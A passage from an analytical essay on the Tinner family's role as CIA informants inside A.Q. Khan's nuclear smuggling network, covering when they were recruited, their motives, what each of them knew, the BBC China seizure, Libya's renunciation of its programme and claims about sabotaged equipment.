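But an early recruitment date could have earned the Tinners some credit. When the judges asked what the cooperation had achieved, three or four years of reporting would have been a much better answer than four months. When they asked why nobody had gone to the authorities sooner, Urs could have replied that he had. His silence is therefore some evidence against an early date, though how strong it is depends on whether he was protecting the plea bargain.

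Urs had told a different story outside the courtroom. Swissinfo reported that he confirmed on Swiss television in January 2009 that the CIA had approached him. That is hard to reconcile with Friedrich making the first contact alone. The two accounts could both be true if the CIA approached Urs in Dubai and Friedrich, unaware of this, later opened talks for the family, or if Friedrich meant only the contacts that led to the contract. But one of them may also have lied. In 2009 Urs had just spent more than four years in custody and wanted the public to see him as someone who had helped the Americans. Friedrich wanted the judges to approve a deal in 2012.

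Urs's statements to investigators about Libya also fit poorly with the early date. He said he had learned from Tahir that the centrifuges were for Libya only shortly before the seizure of the BBC China, although an electrician at a training course had earlier let slip that he lived in Libya. Marco said the Americans had confirmed to him that the programme was Libyan. If both were telling the truth, a CIA source of four years did not know who the network's biggest customer was until the very end, the agency knew more than he did, and his early reporting on Libya can't have been worth much. More likely they were playing down what they knew, since knowing the customer made the offence worse.

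Dated reports from Urs to the CIA would settle the matter, and some may once have existed. In March 2005 the German magazine *Focus*, as quoted by Arms Control Wonk, said investigators had found reports in Tinner's files that "only make sense if they were written for an intelligence service". The investigators thought the service might be the CIA or the US Defense Intelligence Agency. *Focus* gave no dates for the reports. A copy of the Swiss police's final report, with 39 folders of attachments, was found in an archive in December 2008, but the seized data carriers and their forensic copies were permanently lost.

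The remaining evidence suggests that the family as a whole became informants in 2003, or in the last weeks of 2002 at the earliest. Urs probably had some contact with the CIA before that. Broad and Sanger's officials, Frantz's intelligence sources and Urs himself all say so, and the officials had no obvious need to invent a separate, earlier recruitment for him. But the officials and the intelligence sources may well be the same few people, and the CIA benefits from a story in which its "daring operations" went on for years. Nobody has produced a dated document, a traced payment or a named case officer to confirm the earlier contact. Any judgment that relies on the early date, whether praise for the agency's patience or blame for its delay, is only as reliable as those interviews.

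A late recruitment could still be consistent with Tenet's claim that spies had been inside the network for years. Frantz's own story suggests that the Tinners weren't the CIA's only source on the network, since the agency learned some other way that Urs was coming to Dubai.

### The British part

Most accounts of the operation mention MI6 but give little detail about its role. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a joint CIA and MI6 undercover operation in Switzerland that broke Swiss law, and says that the Tinners helped both services. Frantz told Fresh Air that MI6 had worked closely with the CIA on Khan throughout, and that by 2003 the British were pressing the Americans to act.

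None of this shows who met the Tinners. The scenes in *Fallout* include American officers, and the contract was with an American front company. The Swiss judges referred to American authorities and American payments when they assessed the cooperation and traced the money. No account places a British officer at Innsbruck or Jenins or mentions British money.

The CIA most likely recruited and paid the family and shared the results with MI6, which added information of its own. If so, MI6 matters more to the argument over when to stop the network than to the recruitment. But services that run a source together usually agree on which of them will appear in the paperwork, so the absence of the British from Swiss records is weak evidence that MI6 had no part in the recruitment. The institute may also know more than it published, because it had been advising the Swiss prosecutors.

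### Why they did it

Intelligence officers traditionally explain why people spy with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, Randy Burkett argued that this is too crude. He suggested that case officers think instead about how people come to say yes, using six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, abbreviated as RASCLS: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof.

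The Swiss judges settled on two motives, late payment by Tahir and fear of refusing the Americans. The Tinners needed cash because they had built up expensive stock for a customer who wasn't paying, and no honest buyer was likely to take over the order. The CIA offered to buy some of the unsold valves. The accountants' tally of Tahir's money ends in October 2002, a few months before Innsbruck.

The judges' emphasis on fear raises a difficulty for Friedrich's claim that he approached the CIA first. If the Tinners cooperated because they feared the consequences of refusing the Americans, then the Americans had presumably come to them with a threat. Albright and Brannan thought that the CIA had most likely forced the family to switch sides, which agrees with the judges and with Frantz's bar-room story, though the three accounts put the pressure in different years. Friedrich could also have gone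 to the CIA out of fear, having guessed that investigators were closing in, but nobody seems to have asked him whether he did.

Burkett's principles fit the story in *Fallout* better than MICE does. The officer in Dubai does Urs small favours, pays for dinners, gives him modest sums and offers protection, so that Urs feels indebted. Once Urs has taken 500 dollars for a little information, he finds it harder to withhold more. When the CIA wants the rest of the family, it can point to a son or brother who has already agreed. The principles make a slow recruitment from 1999 psychologically believable, but they don't show that it happened, because they could just as well describe a quick one in the spring of 2003 with Friedrich recruited first.

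The Tinners' own account leaves most of this out. Dawn's *Dr Khan network suspect tipped off CIA* reported that Urs focused on his tip-off about the Libyan shipment in the television documentary, and a CIA spokesman declined to discuss him. Frantz accepted that Urs had run physical risks, and the Swiss judges had also counted the danger of leaving Khan's operation in his favour. That danger might have led him to welcome the CIA's protection, which would not discredit him.

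Ideology or a change of heart is the only motive for which no side has good evidence. If Urs began working with the CIA in 1999, he kept equipping workshops and training technicians for four more years, possibly on the agency's instructions. If the family began in 2003, it had by its own admission already spent four or five years helping what it knew might be a weapons programme, and it stopped when the money ran short.

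Swiss law allowed a reduced sentence for active repentance, but only for conduct that was "special, voluntary and unselfish". The Bundesstrafgericht decided that the Tinners' dealings with the Americans did not qualify, whatever form they had taken. The judges saw those dealings as a further offence, though one that nobody could prosecute, and held it against the family that it had profited from them instead of reporting to the Swiss authorities. At the end of the trial, the court confiscated the remaining CIA money it could reach, just under 170,000 francs in the accounts of Marco's company, as the proceeds of that offence.

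## What the Tinners could see from inside the network

The intelligence the CIA bought depended on what the three men came across in their ordinary work. A supplier needs a drawing to make a part, and he has to know how many to make, by when, where to send them and who will pay. He does not need to know who will use the part or what the other suppliers are making. The middlemen relied on this, and the Malaysian Inspector General of Police reported that they spread orders over several countries to obscure where the components came from. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) recorded Albright's view that most of the companies involved did not know what they were contributing to.

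The Tinners were well informed, partly because the three of them covered the engineering, the paperwork and the shop floor. It is uncertain how much they shared with each other. Urs said he once copied some documents and asked his father what he thought of them, but got no answer. Marco said his father explained the test cascades to him only in outline. Both were suspects when they said this, so they had reason to understate what they knew.

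### Friedrich, the valve maker

The judgment that convicted the Tinners, the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), is the most detailed record of what each man saw. At the October 1998 meeting with Khan and Tahir, according to the minutes, the Tinners took on the training for two installations called AN09 and AN19, including the pipework "up to the machines". Friedrich insisted that nobody at the meeting had mentioned centrifuges, but he conceded that the two numbers stood for nine and nineteen centrifuges.

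An engineer with his background could have worked out that nine machines on one gas circuit, then nineteen, then a workshop able to make parts for 2,000 a year were the stages of a test programme leading to a factory.

He also knew the suppliers. Swiss investigators believed that he strongly influenced which firms made the centrifuge components. The Malaysian police said he kept no stock himself but had European companies make the goods and arranged their delivery to Dubai. He told the court that the family had also supplied a feed system, built by another firm, for solid uranium hexafluoride. A list of those firms would have been very useful to the CIA, because governments could then visit or watch them.

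His information about the customer was less reliable. If he really believed the work was for Pakistan, as he said, and told the CIA so, the agency would have had a good description of a plant but been wrong about which country it was for.

### Marco, the paperwork

Marco's files were probably the most useful thing the family had. He wrote in custody that each of Tahir's orders before 1998 came with an end-user certificate. The network routinely used false certificates, but even these could help an investigator, because they named cover companies, and the same name on two seemingly unrelated shipments would connect them.

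Prosecutors confronted him with two older items. Around October 1997, he had confirmed an order from the Dubai workshop for a set of articles that together are typical of uranium enrichment. In February 1999, under the code name Patlu, he had reported on deliveries to Dubai and on making bellows for Khan. He replied that he had not known who belonged to the network.

Marco's accounts handled both incoming and outgoing payments. The incoming payments would have shown how Tahir moved funds, and the outgoing ones showed who the subcontractors were. When Tahir began to pay late, Marco was one of the first to know that something was wrong in Dubai. But the accounts traced the money back only as far as Tahir, and they didn't have to include any reference to Libya.

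Urs also sent Marco lists of things the workshop needed. Marco wrote that the items became increasingly "curious", and that from 2000 he answered fewer of the requests. He had an obvious reason to backdate his doubts. Still, analysts can learn more from such lists than from delivery records, because the lists show what the buyer still lacks.

The invoice that Albright and Rietz used to work out the price of the valves came from the company's files and was addressed to the network's South African branch. So the family had done business with a workshop that police did not raid until September 2004, 15 months after the contract with the CIA. No public source establishes whether the Tinners told the CIA about the workshop. If they did, the Americans may have chosen to wait or needed more evidence before going to Pretoria.

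### Urs, the workshop supervisor

Urs was closest to the hardware, but by his own account he took a while to understand it. He told German investigators that he first saw the label "P1" on a drawing and asked Tahir about it, but still didn't know what it meant. About six months later, he gathered from conversations with Khan or Tahir that the P1 was a centrifuge. Khan then gave him an assembly drawing so that he could teach people to put one together. Once he started scanning documents, he knew exactly what the network was building. He was vaguer with the Swiss, and the judges called those answers very evasive by comparison.

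Whoever scanned the drawings could also have copied them. Tahir said that one set of the digitised files went to the Libyans. A second set, if it reached the Americans, would have let weapons laboratories study the design Libya had bought, which is hard to do from an invoice or a photograph.

Other papers show how much someone in his position could learn from purchasing alone. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces a few of the hundreds of documents that Albright's institute obtained on SCOPE's aluminium purchases. One delivery was of tubes 212 millimetres across and 2.3 metres long, each of which SCOPE cut into two outer casings for P2 centrifuges. By doubling the number of tubes, an informant would have known roughly how many centrifuges the network was preparing for. The 2,208 casings later found on the BBC China needed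 1,104 such tubes.

A June 2002 invoice in Urs's name also covered high-strength tubes for P1 rotors. The tubes were on the international control lists, and a company near SCOPE machined them. Urs was also the contact on a November 2001 note for aluminium that a Swiss firm, Kirag, made into motor housings. The housings then went to Turkey, where another part of the network installed the motors. Urs could therefore follow a single component through three countries.

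It is less clear how much the Tinners knew about shipping dates. Urs knew what left Malaysia and when, but Tahir sent the containers on from Dubai. The Malaysian police wrote that only Tahir and Urs were said to know about the arrangements for Libya. The police presumably got this from Tahir, and it suited them because they were eager to show that SCOPE's managers knew nothing.

### What an order for valves gives away

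An order for 1,382 vacuum valves, the number in the Swiss indictment, would prove very little to an analyst who knew nothing else about it, because vacuum valves have many industrial uses.

The indictment described the P64 control unit as a system for feeding gas into a cascade of 64 units and withdrawing it again. The engineer acquitted in 2014 had worked on a new version that, according to the Bundesstrafgericht, could drive the vacuum valves and the motor of each of the 64 machines separately, instead of from one central controller. Marco had given him a disc with wiring diagrams and a description of the original inverters, the power supplies that drive the motors. Sixty-four motor-driven machines that share one gas circuit and have their own valves form a centrifuge cascade, and it is hard to think of another use for such a control unit.

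The number of valves then gives a rough size. Each centrifuge has one gas stream going in and two coming out, so it might need anything from one valve to three:

- With three valves per machine, 1,382 valves would equip about 460 centrifuges, or seven cascades of 64.
- With one valve per machine, they would equip 1,382 centrifuges, or about 21 cascades.

Neither division gives a whole number, so the order probably included spares or allowed for cascades of other sizes. Libya's three test cascades had 92 machines in total and would have used at most 276 valves. The buyer was ordering five times as many, so he meant to go beyond testing.

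The estimate is also much too low. By the same reasoning, a plant of 10,000 centrifuges would have needed at least 10,000 valves, so an analyst relying on the family's orders would have underestimated the size of the plant Libya wanted by a factor of seven to 22. The Tinners may have had only the first instalment, or other suppliers may have had the rest. But the family delivered no more than 200 valves, so an analyst who used the order to measure Libya's progress would have greatly overestimated it.

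An analyst can't tell from the valves what the centrifuges were for. That takes Friedrich's diagram of the 5,832 centrifuges, which shows enrichment to 90 percent, a weapons-grade level. The secrecy also suggests a weapons program, though smugglers of harmless goods use code names too.

The Tinners had the valve order, the control unit and the diagram between them, and Libya never got as far as building the plant. That is the best case for a source like this, but it requires someone who can understand the material. According to Simon & Schuster's extract from *Fallout*, the weapons expert on the Jenins break-in was there to assess the documents on the spot, before closer study at headquarters.

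### What none of them could see

Khan could supply some things from Pakistan without his European partners. Tahir, the network's chief organiser, told the Malaysian police that uranium hexafluoride was flown from Pakistan to Libya around 2001, and complete centrifuges in 2001 or 2002. He knew this only because Khan had told him, so the Tinners had little chance of hearing about the flights.

The Tinners could see even less of Khan's trade with North Korea, because he handled it himself, separately from his foreign associates. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American metallurgist Siegfried Hecker a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. ISIS (2011) noted that its machines appeared to derive from the P2, and that the cascades were close in size to a 344-machine design that Khan had given his network. Someone who knew the network's drawings could recognise the plant from Hecker's description,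 but nobody could have predicted it from the order books in Jenins or Dubai.

The Tinners saw only part of the other suppliers' work. Tahir claimed that the BBC China was also carrying castings and dynamos from a Turkish supplier for Workshop 1001, and that these went on to Libya untouched. He said that two weeks after the seizure he shipped electrical cabinets and voltage regulators for another Turkish supplier, and that these arrived too. The Malaysian police were keen to report this because it made the focus on their own country look unfair, but Swiss investigators also concluded that part of the ship's cargo had escaped detection and reached Libya. If the tip about the ship came from Urs, the missed goods were the ones he had no part in making. Someone may instead have chosen to let them through.

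The Tinners may not have been able to tell what Libya wanted the plant for. The judges found that they had no contact with the Libyan regime, although Tahir said that Friedrich and Urs had trained Libyan technicians. Libya has maintained that it never made a final decision to build a bomb, and the judges thought this was probably true. The Tinners could report that Libya was buying the means to make weapons-grade uranium, but there may have been no decision to build a bomb for them to report.

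The family did not attend the meetings where terms, prices and rival customers came up. Tahir described talks between Khan and a Libyan delegation under Mohamad Matuq Mohamad in Istanbul in 1997, and later in Casablanca and Dubai. Urs might have heard something from Tahir afterwards, but it would have been gossip, limited to what Tahir chose to share.

### Other ways of finding out

An informant is one of several ways to learn about a hidden enrichment plant, and each fails differently.

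| Source | How early it warns | How specific it is | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider among the suppliers | When the buyer places an order, or even asks for a price | Drawings, quantities, names, delivery dates | He guesses the customer wrongly, sees only his own share, or shades his story |
| Satellite images | When digging starts | Exact place and size | Buildings with different uses can look alike |
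| Intercepted messages | When the parties start talking | Names, relationships, some dates | Code names and euphemisms; talk that leads to nothing |
| Customs and trade records | When goods cross a border | Weights, dimensions, addresses | False certificates, and parts that look ordinary |
| Inspectors' samples | After nuclear material has reached a site | The kind of uranium that touched a surface | Second-hand equipment can carry the last owner's uranium |

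Intercepts were the source most likely to match the Tinners on timing. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) eavesdropped on Khan and that the picture became clearer in 2000 and 2001, though some officials told the paper that the intelligence was still too limited to act on. That is believable, because the messages would have been hard to interpret without background knowledge. The 1998 minutes refer to "machines", and Marco signed himself Patlu. But ISIS notes that the aluminium suppliers and buyers corresponded openly, and a fax giving tube dimensions would mean a lot to anyone who already had a P2 drawing.

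Customs records contained plenty of data, but nobody had a reason to look at it. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory when five containers left Malaysia in August 2003. Satellites followed the shipment to Dubai, where the network relabelled it as "used machinery". A customs officer there would have seen nothing else, and the satellites could follow the right ship only if somebody knew which one it was.

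Satellite images and procurement data also worked well together in Iran. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis quotes the trade journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had spent about a year firming up their suspicions of an enrichment plant at Natanz. They relied partly on high-resolution images, supported by procurement information. The two very large holes in the ground there could have had several explanations, and the Iranian opposition group that announced the site in August 2002 wrongly said it was for producing nuclear fuel.

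The same combination went badly wrong in Syria, partly because of the Tinners' papers. An Associated Press story carried by Lincoln Daily News (2011) said investigators looking for another customer of Khan's had picked out an industrial complex at Al-Hasakah after a Kuwaiti newspaper reported a secret programme in the city. Satellite images of the complex strikingly resembled enrichment plant plans that the Swiss had seized in the Tinner case. Libya had handed over a second set of the plans.

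The plans were certainly authentic and very detailed. In Arms Control Wonk (2011), Lewis recalled Albright's report that the drawings for Libya even fixed the position of the toilet-paper holders. But The Pessoptimist (2011) recounts that a German journalist, Paul-Anton Krüger, looked into the site's history as a spinning factory and found the chief engineer of the original project from the early 1980s. It also quotes Lewis's conclusion that the site "always has been" a textile factory. The investigators had accurate inside information about what to look for, which made a coincidental match with the plans look like evidence.

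Insiders can also correct the record years later. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya initially told the IAEA that it had turned to Khan's network in 1995, but admitted to contacts going back to 1984 after members of the network gave the agency a different account. Satellite images and swab samples could not have revealed a conversation from 1984. The article does not name the members who talked.

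### Did the Tinners reveal Iran's centrifuges?

Gary Samore credited the CIA's relationship with the Tinners with the first indications that Iran had acquired centrifuges. The dates make that difficult.

Iran bought from Khan in 1987, and Tahir dated his shipment of used centrifuges to Iran to 1994 or 1995. Urs did not reach Dubai until 1998 or 1999, so he saw neither transaction. Friedrich had known Khan long enough to have heard about both, but nobody claims that he was reporting to the CIA before December 2002. Washington had given the IAEA the coordinates of Natanz about six months before that, and its analysts had suspected the site since about the end of 2001. A family recruited in 2003 could have added a great deal about what Iran had bought, but could not have provided the first sign of Natanz.

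If Samore was describing what he learned in office, Urs must have passed on the information before the Clinton administration ended in January 2001, at most three years after Urs reached Dubai.

Lewis thought Ron Suskind's statement that American intelligence had turned Urs in the 1990s helped to explain why the Clinton administration worked so hard to cut off foreign help for Iran's uranium conversion plant at Esfahan. But Washington could have objected to the plant without any informant in Dubai, because uranium conversion is a worrying capability in its own right. It would also be circular to use the early recruitment to explain what Washington knew, and then treat that knowledge as proof of the early recruitment.

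Urs's statements to investigators, as the judges summarised them, don't support Samore either. He said he went months without understanding what the parts were, and he talked about Pakistan and Libya but not Iran. ISIS adds that in March 2002 he had SCOPE complain about poor aluminium tubes, which suggests he wanted the centrifuges to work, though an informant keeping up his cover would also have had to complain.

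## How far their reports ended Libya's programme

The Tinners' reputation as informants depends mostly on Libya. The case for them is that Urs tipped off the CIA about a cargo of centrifuge parts, which let American and British intelligence have the BBC China, a German freighter, diverted to Italy in October 2003. On this account, the seizure pushed Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, into renouncing his nuclear weapons programme on 19 December. His disclosures then ended the network, and Khan apologised on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004.

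The family probably helped catch the ship. They contributed less to the later steps, because London and Washington already knew a lot about the Libyan order, and Libya had begun to talk about disarming before the Tinners signed anything.

### The tip

Urs was vague about the tip-off he claimed in *The Spy from the Rhine Valley*, a Swiss television documentary of January 2009. According to Swissinfo, he said he had told the CIA in 2003 that Libya was about to receive equipment for making an atomic bomb. Dawn reports that he described a delivery of centrifuge parts. Neither report gives the month or the name of the person he told.

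If he really learned about the Libyan customer from Tahir shortly before the seizure, as he told German investigators, he could have passed the news on in time. But the British would have learned little from it, because their intelligence services had already concluded by July 2002 that Khan's network was central to Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

Details of the cargo would have been more useful. SCOPE, the Malaysian factory where Urs worked, sent its last consignment in August 2003, about two months after the family signed with the CIA. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper whose article is friendly to Khan, points out that Urs sent the parts to Dubai. An informant who had shipped centrifuge parts would probably have told the CIA, which is better evidence of a tip than anything Urs said on television. His role is also awkward for the CIA, because one of its informants had helped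 make and ship the parts it was pleased to intercept.

The CIA also had Marco's help by the time of the seizure. Six of its agents came to him on 21 June 2003, 15 weeks earlier, with what they called a search warrant and got him to cooperate, according to the Swiss parliamentary report cited by Swissinfo.

The press reports add little evidence. In February 2005 *Der Spiegel*, as quoted by Arms Control Wonk, reported that Urs had left Malaysia in November 2003 and that the Malaysian authorities thought he meant to disappear. A month later *Focus* wrote that his being an American informant "would explain" why the Americans stopped the ship, a deduction from papers that investigators thought looked like intelligence reports. Neither passage cites anyone who knew what he had told the CIA.

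Ron Suskind went further, writing that the CIA planned the seizure and Urs's exit together. Accounts differ on when he left. The *Express Tribune* says he vanished after the last consignment, which left in August. Others say he left SCOPE in October, and *Der Spiegel* says he left the country in November. If *Der Spiegel* is right, he stayed in Malaysia for about a month after the seizure, which is odd if the CIA was protecting him as a source. Secrecy may have made this safer. According to *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the governments kept the seizure quiet for some time, and Tahir said he was still shipping goods to Libya two weeks later.

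The New York Times report of a CIA penetration of SCOPE, which OODA Loop reprinted, describes "Tinner" as the network's operative in the factory. Taken literally, this means the CIA's source was someone else. Whoever briefed the paper may have chosen that wording to hide that Tinner was an informant, or the CIA may have had another source in the factory.

The Robb-Silberman commission, a presidential panel that reviewed American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, was the best-placed outside judge of the operation. The Libya chapter of its 2005 report, *Case Study*, attributes the detection of the ship and its cargo to "a variety of innovative collection efforts", which it could not describe in public. So a tip was at most one of several things that led to the ship. But the commission also found that technical intelligence, such as intercepts and satellite images, had contributed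 little to assessments of Libya's nuclear programme. That makes human sources more important, though the chapter names none.

The Bundesstrafgericht, working without the destroyed files, could not tell whether, or how far, the family had helped to uncover Libya's enrichment effort.

Urs most likely told the CIA what was leaving SCOPE and when. Tahir arranged the next leg from Dubai, so the agency probably needed satellites and other sources to find the right ship.

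### What London and Washington already knew

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees intelligence assessments for ministers, had been following the Libyan order for three years when the family signed its contract. The committee's papers, which an official inquiry reviewed in 2004, show that the JIC noted in April 2000 that someone was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one customer in the Middle East, probably Libya, and that the evidence pointed to Khan. By September it was reporting that the network was expanding to mass-produce parts for large cascades.

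In March 2002 the JIC assessed that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had his own production in Malaysia. Later intelligence identified more people in the supply chain, banks in several countries, and the shipping companies. In January 2003 the committee was particularly worried about how far Libya might get with the network's help. The British had held off acting until then to learn more, but now judged it too dangerous to let Khan carry on.

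The American chronology is similar. According to the commission's *Case Study*, the intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan's centrifuge shipments were going to Libya. In 2001 their analysts moved the earliest date Libya could have a bomb from 2015 to 2007.

This evidence counts heavily against the family's importance if they became informants in 2003, but much less if Urs was reporting from Dubai in 1999 or 2000, as unnamed American officials and Frantz's sources said. The JIC first tied Libya to Khan in the spring of 2000, which fits an early recruitment well. Urs could also have told the CIA about Malaysia before March 2002, since he was already the contact for an aluminium purchase there in November 2001. The official chronologies don't show whether Urs was one of the sources of the important intelligence or whether all of it came from other people.

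The British inquiry credited the breakthrough to years of patient teamwork but said luck had also played an important part. An indebted Swiss engineer's arrival in Dubai would count as luck, and so would a careless phone call.

The CIA had at least one other way into the trade. James Lawler, a retired officer, was chief of its A.Q. Khan Nuclear Takedown Team and a specialist in recruiting spies, according to the University of Texas's Intelligence Studies Project. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network* summarises a November 2025 interview with the Indian news agency ANI in which he described front companies that the CIA set up abroad to pose as vendors of nuclear-related equipment. Vendors learn what their customers lack, so such companies could have given the CIA some of the same information as Marco's order books.

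Lawler's nickname is Mad Dog, so he is very probably the officer who recruits Urs in *Fallout*. Yet The Statesman's summary doesn't mention the Tinners. Lawler may not be free to name his recruits, and he now writes spy novels that draw on his career, so what he emphasises or omits is weak evidence.

### The cargo that got through

According to the Bundesstrafgericht, the BBC China was on its way from Dubai to Libya on 3 October 2003, carrying falsely declared aluminium tubes and other parts. The parts could have gone into 2,208 centrifuges, about a fifth of the Libyan order. Italian authorities seized most of them in port, but the rest went unnoticed and continued to Libya on the same ship.

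The 2,208 were far from working machines. The figure matches the number of P2 casings on board, and Libya still had no P2 rotors. The judgment also cites a November 2004 IAEA inspection of material that the Americans had taken from the ship. The inspectors found almost enough to build 200 L-1 centrifuges, but only a few parts for the L-2. That is hard to reconcile with a cargo of P2 casings, but it matches the parts for 200 L-1s that Libya had received in 1997, so the judges may have confused the ship's cargo with equipment that the Americans later removed from Libya.

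Searchers who rely on an informant can miss goods he doesn't know about. *Der Spiegel* reported that the seized equipment was mostly in wooden cases marked "Scope". If the searchers were working from what Urs knew, they would have expected those cases but not the Turkish castings and dynamos that, by Tahir's account, got through. Once they had found everything he knew about, his information alone would have given them no reason to keep looking. Emptying the whole ship would have caught the rest, but it would have taken longer and made the operation harder to keep secret.

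If Tahir was right, the missed goods were also more useful in the long run, because they were for Workshop 1001, which would have made Libya less dependent on shipments like this one. The mistake did little harm only because Gaddafi gave up the programme 11 weeks later.

The seizure also stopped the delivery of equipment that was not on the ship. Tahir told investigators that the gas-handling system built in South Africa was ready to leave in 2003. The network had planned to send it through Jordan and then considered flying it across Africa, but dropped the idea after losing the BBC China's cargo. Libya could not have fed gas into a large plant without that system, so stopping its delivery probably mattered more than seizing the casings.

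The Tinners may have kept some parts out of Libya more directly. The Institute for Science and International Security (2008) wrote that they were believed to have handed over centrifuge components not yet sent to Libya. It didn't say how many, and the Tinners would have given up little if they could no longer sell the parts.

### Libya's own reasons

Gaddafi had been trying to repair relations with the West since the late 1990s, partly by settling the dispute over the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. He wanted foreign investment, especially American. The *Case Study* says that even before reports of new Libyan purchases arrived in 1999 and 2000, political analysts in Washington thought renouncing the weapons would be a natural next step. A CIA team that tests unorthodox hypotheses later wrote a paper on the idea. But Libya was still buying components, so the analysts would not predict that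 Gaddafi would renounce the weapons.

In March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq, Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence, approached MI6 about giving up the weapons, according to a book extract in The Washington Times (2004). According to *Cooperation in Libya WMD*, an article in the CIA's own journal, Tenet then assigned Stephen Kappes, one of the two most senior officers in the clandestine service, to find out whether Libya was serious. The Americans and the British met Kusa for more than two hours in mid-April and found him "coy and demanding" at first. Gaddafi himself met American and British officials in Tunisia in May, according to the book extract.

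The talks were under way before the Tinners signed their contract in June. If the family began reporting in 2003, their reports cannot have led Libya to begin negotiating.

Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, credited Libya's decision to give up its programme to President Bush, who he believed had made Gaddafi see how dangerous his position was. Feith had helped plan the Iraq war, so he had good reason to find a benefit in it. But the British inquiry thought the war had probably sped up a process that had already started. Hart and Kile, in a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also consider several possible causes for the decision.

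Another reason is that the programme was going badly. The commission's chapter lists poor progress among the factors that may have moved Gaddafi. When the IAEA published its findings in 2008, Jeffrey Lewis said in the Los Angeles Times article *Details told of Libya’s nuclear bid* that the Libyans "didn't seem very competent at this" and had not got their centrifuges working. Gaddafi was offering to trade away a programme that had cost him a lot and produced no enriched uranium.

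But Libya's offer to talk about weapons fell well short of a full confession. The British inquiry thought Gaddafi may for some years have hoped to mend relations with the West while keeping his programmes. By its account, he was still deciding whether to admit everything when London and Washington obtained evidence from the ship to confront him with. Lawler told ANI that when the Americans presented the seized material, "you could have heard a pin drop", and the Libyans then conceded that they had a nuclear programme.

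The seizure probably mattered most here, because without it Gaddafi could have bargained over his chemical weapons and long-range missiles while keeping quiet about the centrifuges. The commission called the evidence from the ship "a critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes, which seems about right. The Swiss judges went further and wrote that the seizure prompted the decision, but they were trying three engineers and had no particular access to Gaddafi's reasoning.

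In Suskind's account, Kappes was also one of the two men who briefed Bush on the coming shipment. If so, the officer in charge of the Libyan talks knew a cargo was on its way and could help decide when to use it. That supports the idea of a planned operation, but it also means the tip was useful largely because negotiations were already under way.

### How the network fell

Pakistan knew about Khan's sales before Libya made its public announcement. The BBC journalist Gordon Corera told the Carnegie Council (2006) that Tenet had confronted President Pervez Musharraf with details of what Khan was doing, in a New York hotel room a few months before the announcement. Lawler regards this confrontation as the turning point, and Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025) quotes him calling the evidence "absolutely incontrovertible".

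Nobody has said publicly what the evidence was. The CIA had copied files at Jenins that June, so Tenet may have brought Tinner papers. If he did, the family's records may have damaged Khan more at the hotel meeting than the tip about the ship did. This is a guess, and Lawler's front companies could have supplied the material instead.

Whatever Tenet showed him, Musharraf did not publicly remove Khan for months. Corera considered the Libyan announcement the most important event in Khan's downfall, but also cited the inspectors' visit to Natanz in Iran. A phone call from the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, at the end of January 2004 finally ended Khan's career. Khan's middlemen in South Africa seem to have blamed Libya. One of them wrote "They fed us to the dogs" in a text message to another after the Libyan admission, according to Arms Control Wonk.

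### Without the Tinners

If the CIA recruited the family in 2003, the network would almost certainly have fallen even if they had refused. British intelligence had identified Khan, Tahir, Dubai's role and the Malaysian factory by the spring of 2002, and by January 2003 it was no longer willing to wait. The Tinners' refusal might have changed the timing, but it is hard to see what else it would have changed.

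It is less certain whether the ship would have been stopped without the Tinners' reports. Knowing the factory and the shipping companies, the agencies would probably have caught some consignment eventually. But governments are reluctant to stop a foreign freighter when they are unsure what it carries, and a search that found nothing would have been embarrassing and would have warned the buyer. An informant who had packed the cases could tell them the search was worth the risk. That may have been the most valuable thing Urs gave the CIA, though no official has said so.

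Libya would probably have given up its nuclear programme without the Tinners, since it was already negotiating, wanted investment and had little to lose. It might have taken longer and admitted less, but there would have been time to put that right. The commission's *Case Study* reports that a 2004 intelligence estimate found the forecast of a Libyan bomb in 2007 unrealistic because it had ignored Libya's difficulties. Analysts had repeatedly taken the purchase of parts as proof that the buyer could make them work.

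If Urs was reporting from 1999 or 2000, it is much harder to say how far his reports helped end Libya's programme. Some of what the British and Americans knew by 2002 may have come from him, and without him they might have needed another year or two to understand the network. The CIA has not released the reports needed to judge how much they would have missed.

A year's delay would probably not have given Gaddafi a bomb, since he had no P2 rotors. But the gas-handling equipment in South Africa would probably have reached him, along with more casings and whatever else SCOPE had time to make.

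## Claims that the Tinners passed on sabotaged equipment

In August 2008, officials told Broad and Sanger of The New York Times that the Tinners had helped the CIA get defective nuclear equipment to Libya and Iran. If so, the family slowed both programmes directly, regardless of how useful its reports to the CIA were. This would also be the best evidence that the Tinners made any difference in Iran.

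The claim is true only if someone sabotaged equipment, the equipment passed through Khan's network, and the Tinners were involved. The evidence for sabotage is good, at least for one kind of equipment. The evidence that the equipment passed through the network is weaker, and the evidence that the Tinners were involved is weaker still.

### The pumps and the power supply

Inspectors found identical damaged vacuum pumps in Libya and Iran. They traced the pumps to a German manufacturer, Pfeiffer Vacuum, and from there to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The German magazine *Focus* had published the outline of this story in November 2005, almost three years before the Times. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, *Focus* reported that national laboratories had bought seven Pfeiffer pumps in 2000 and that these had ended up in Iran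 and Libya.

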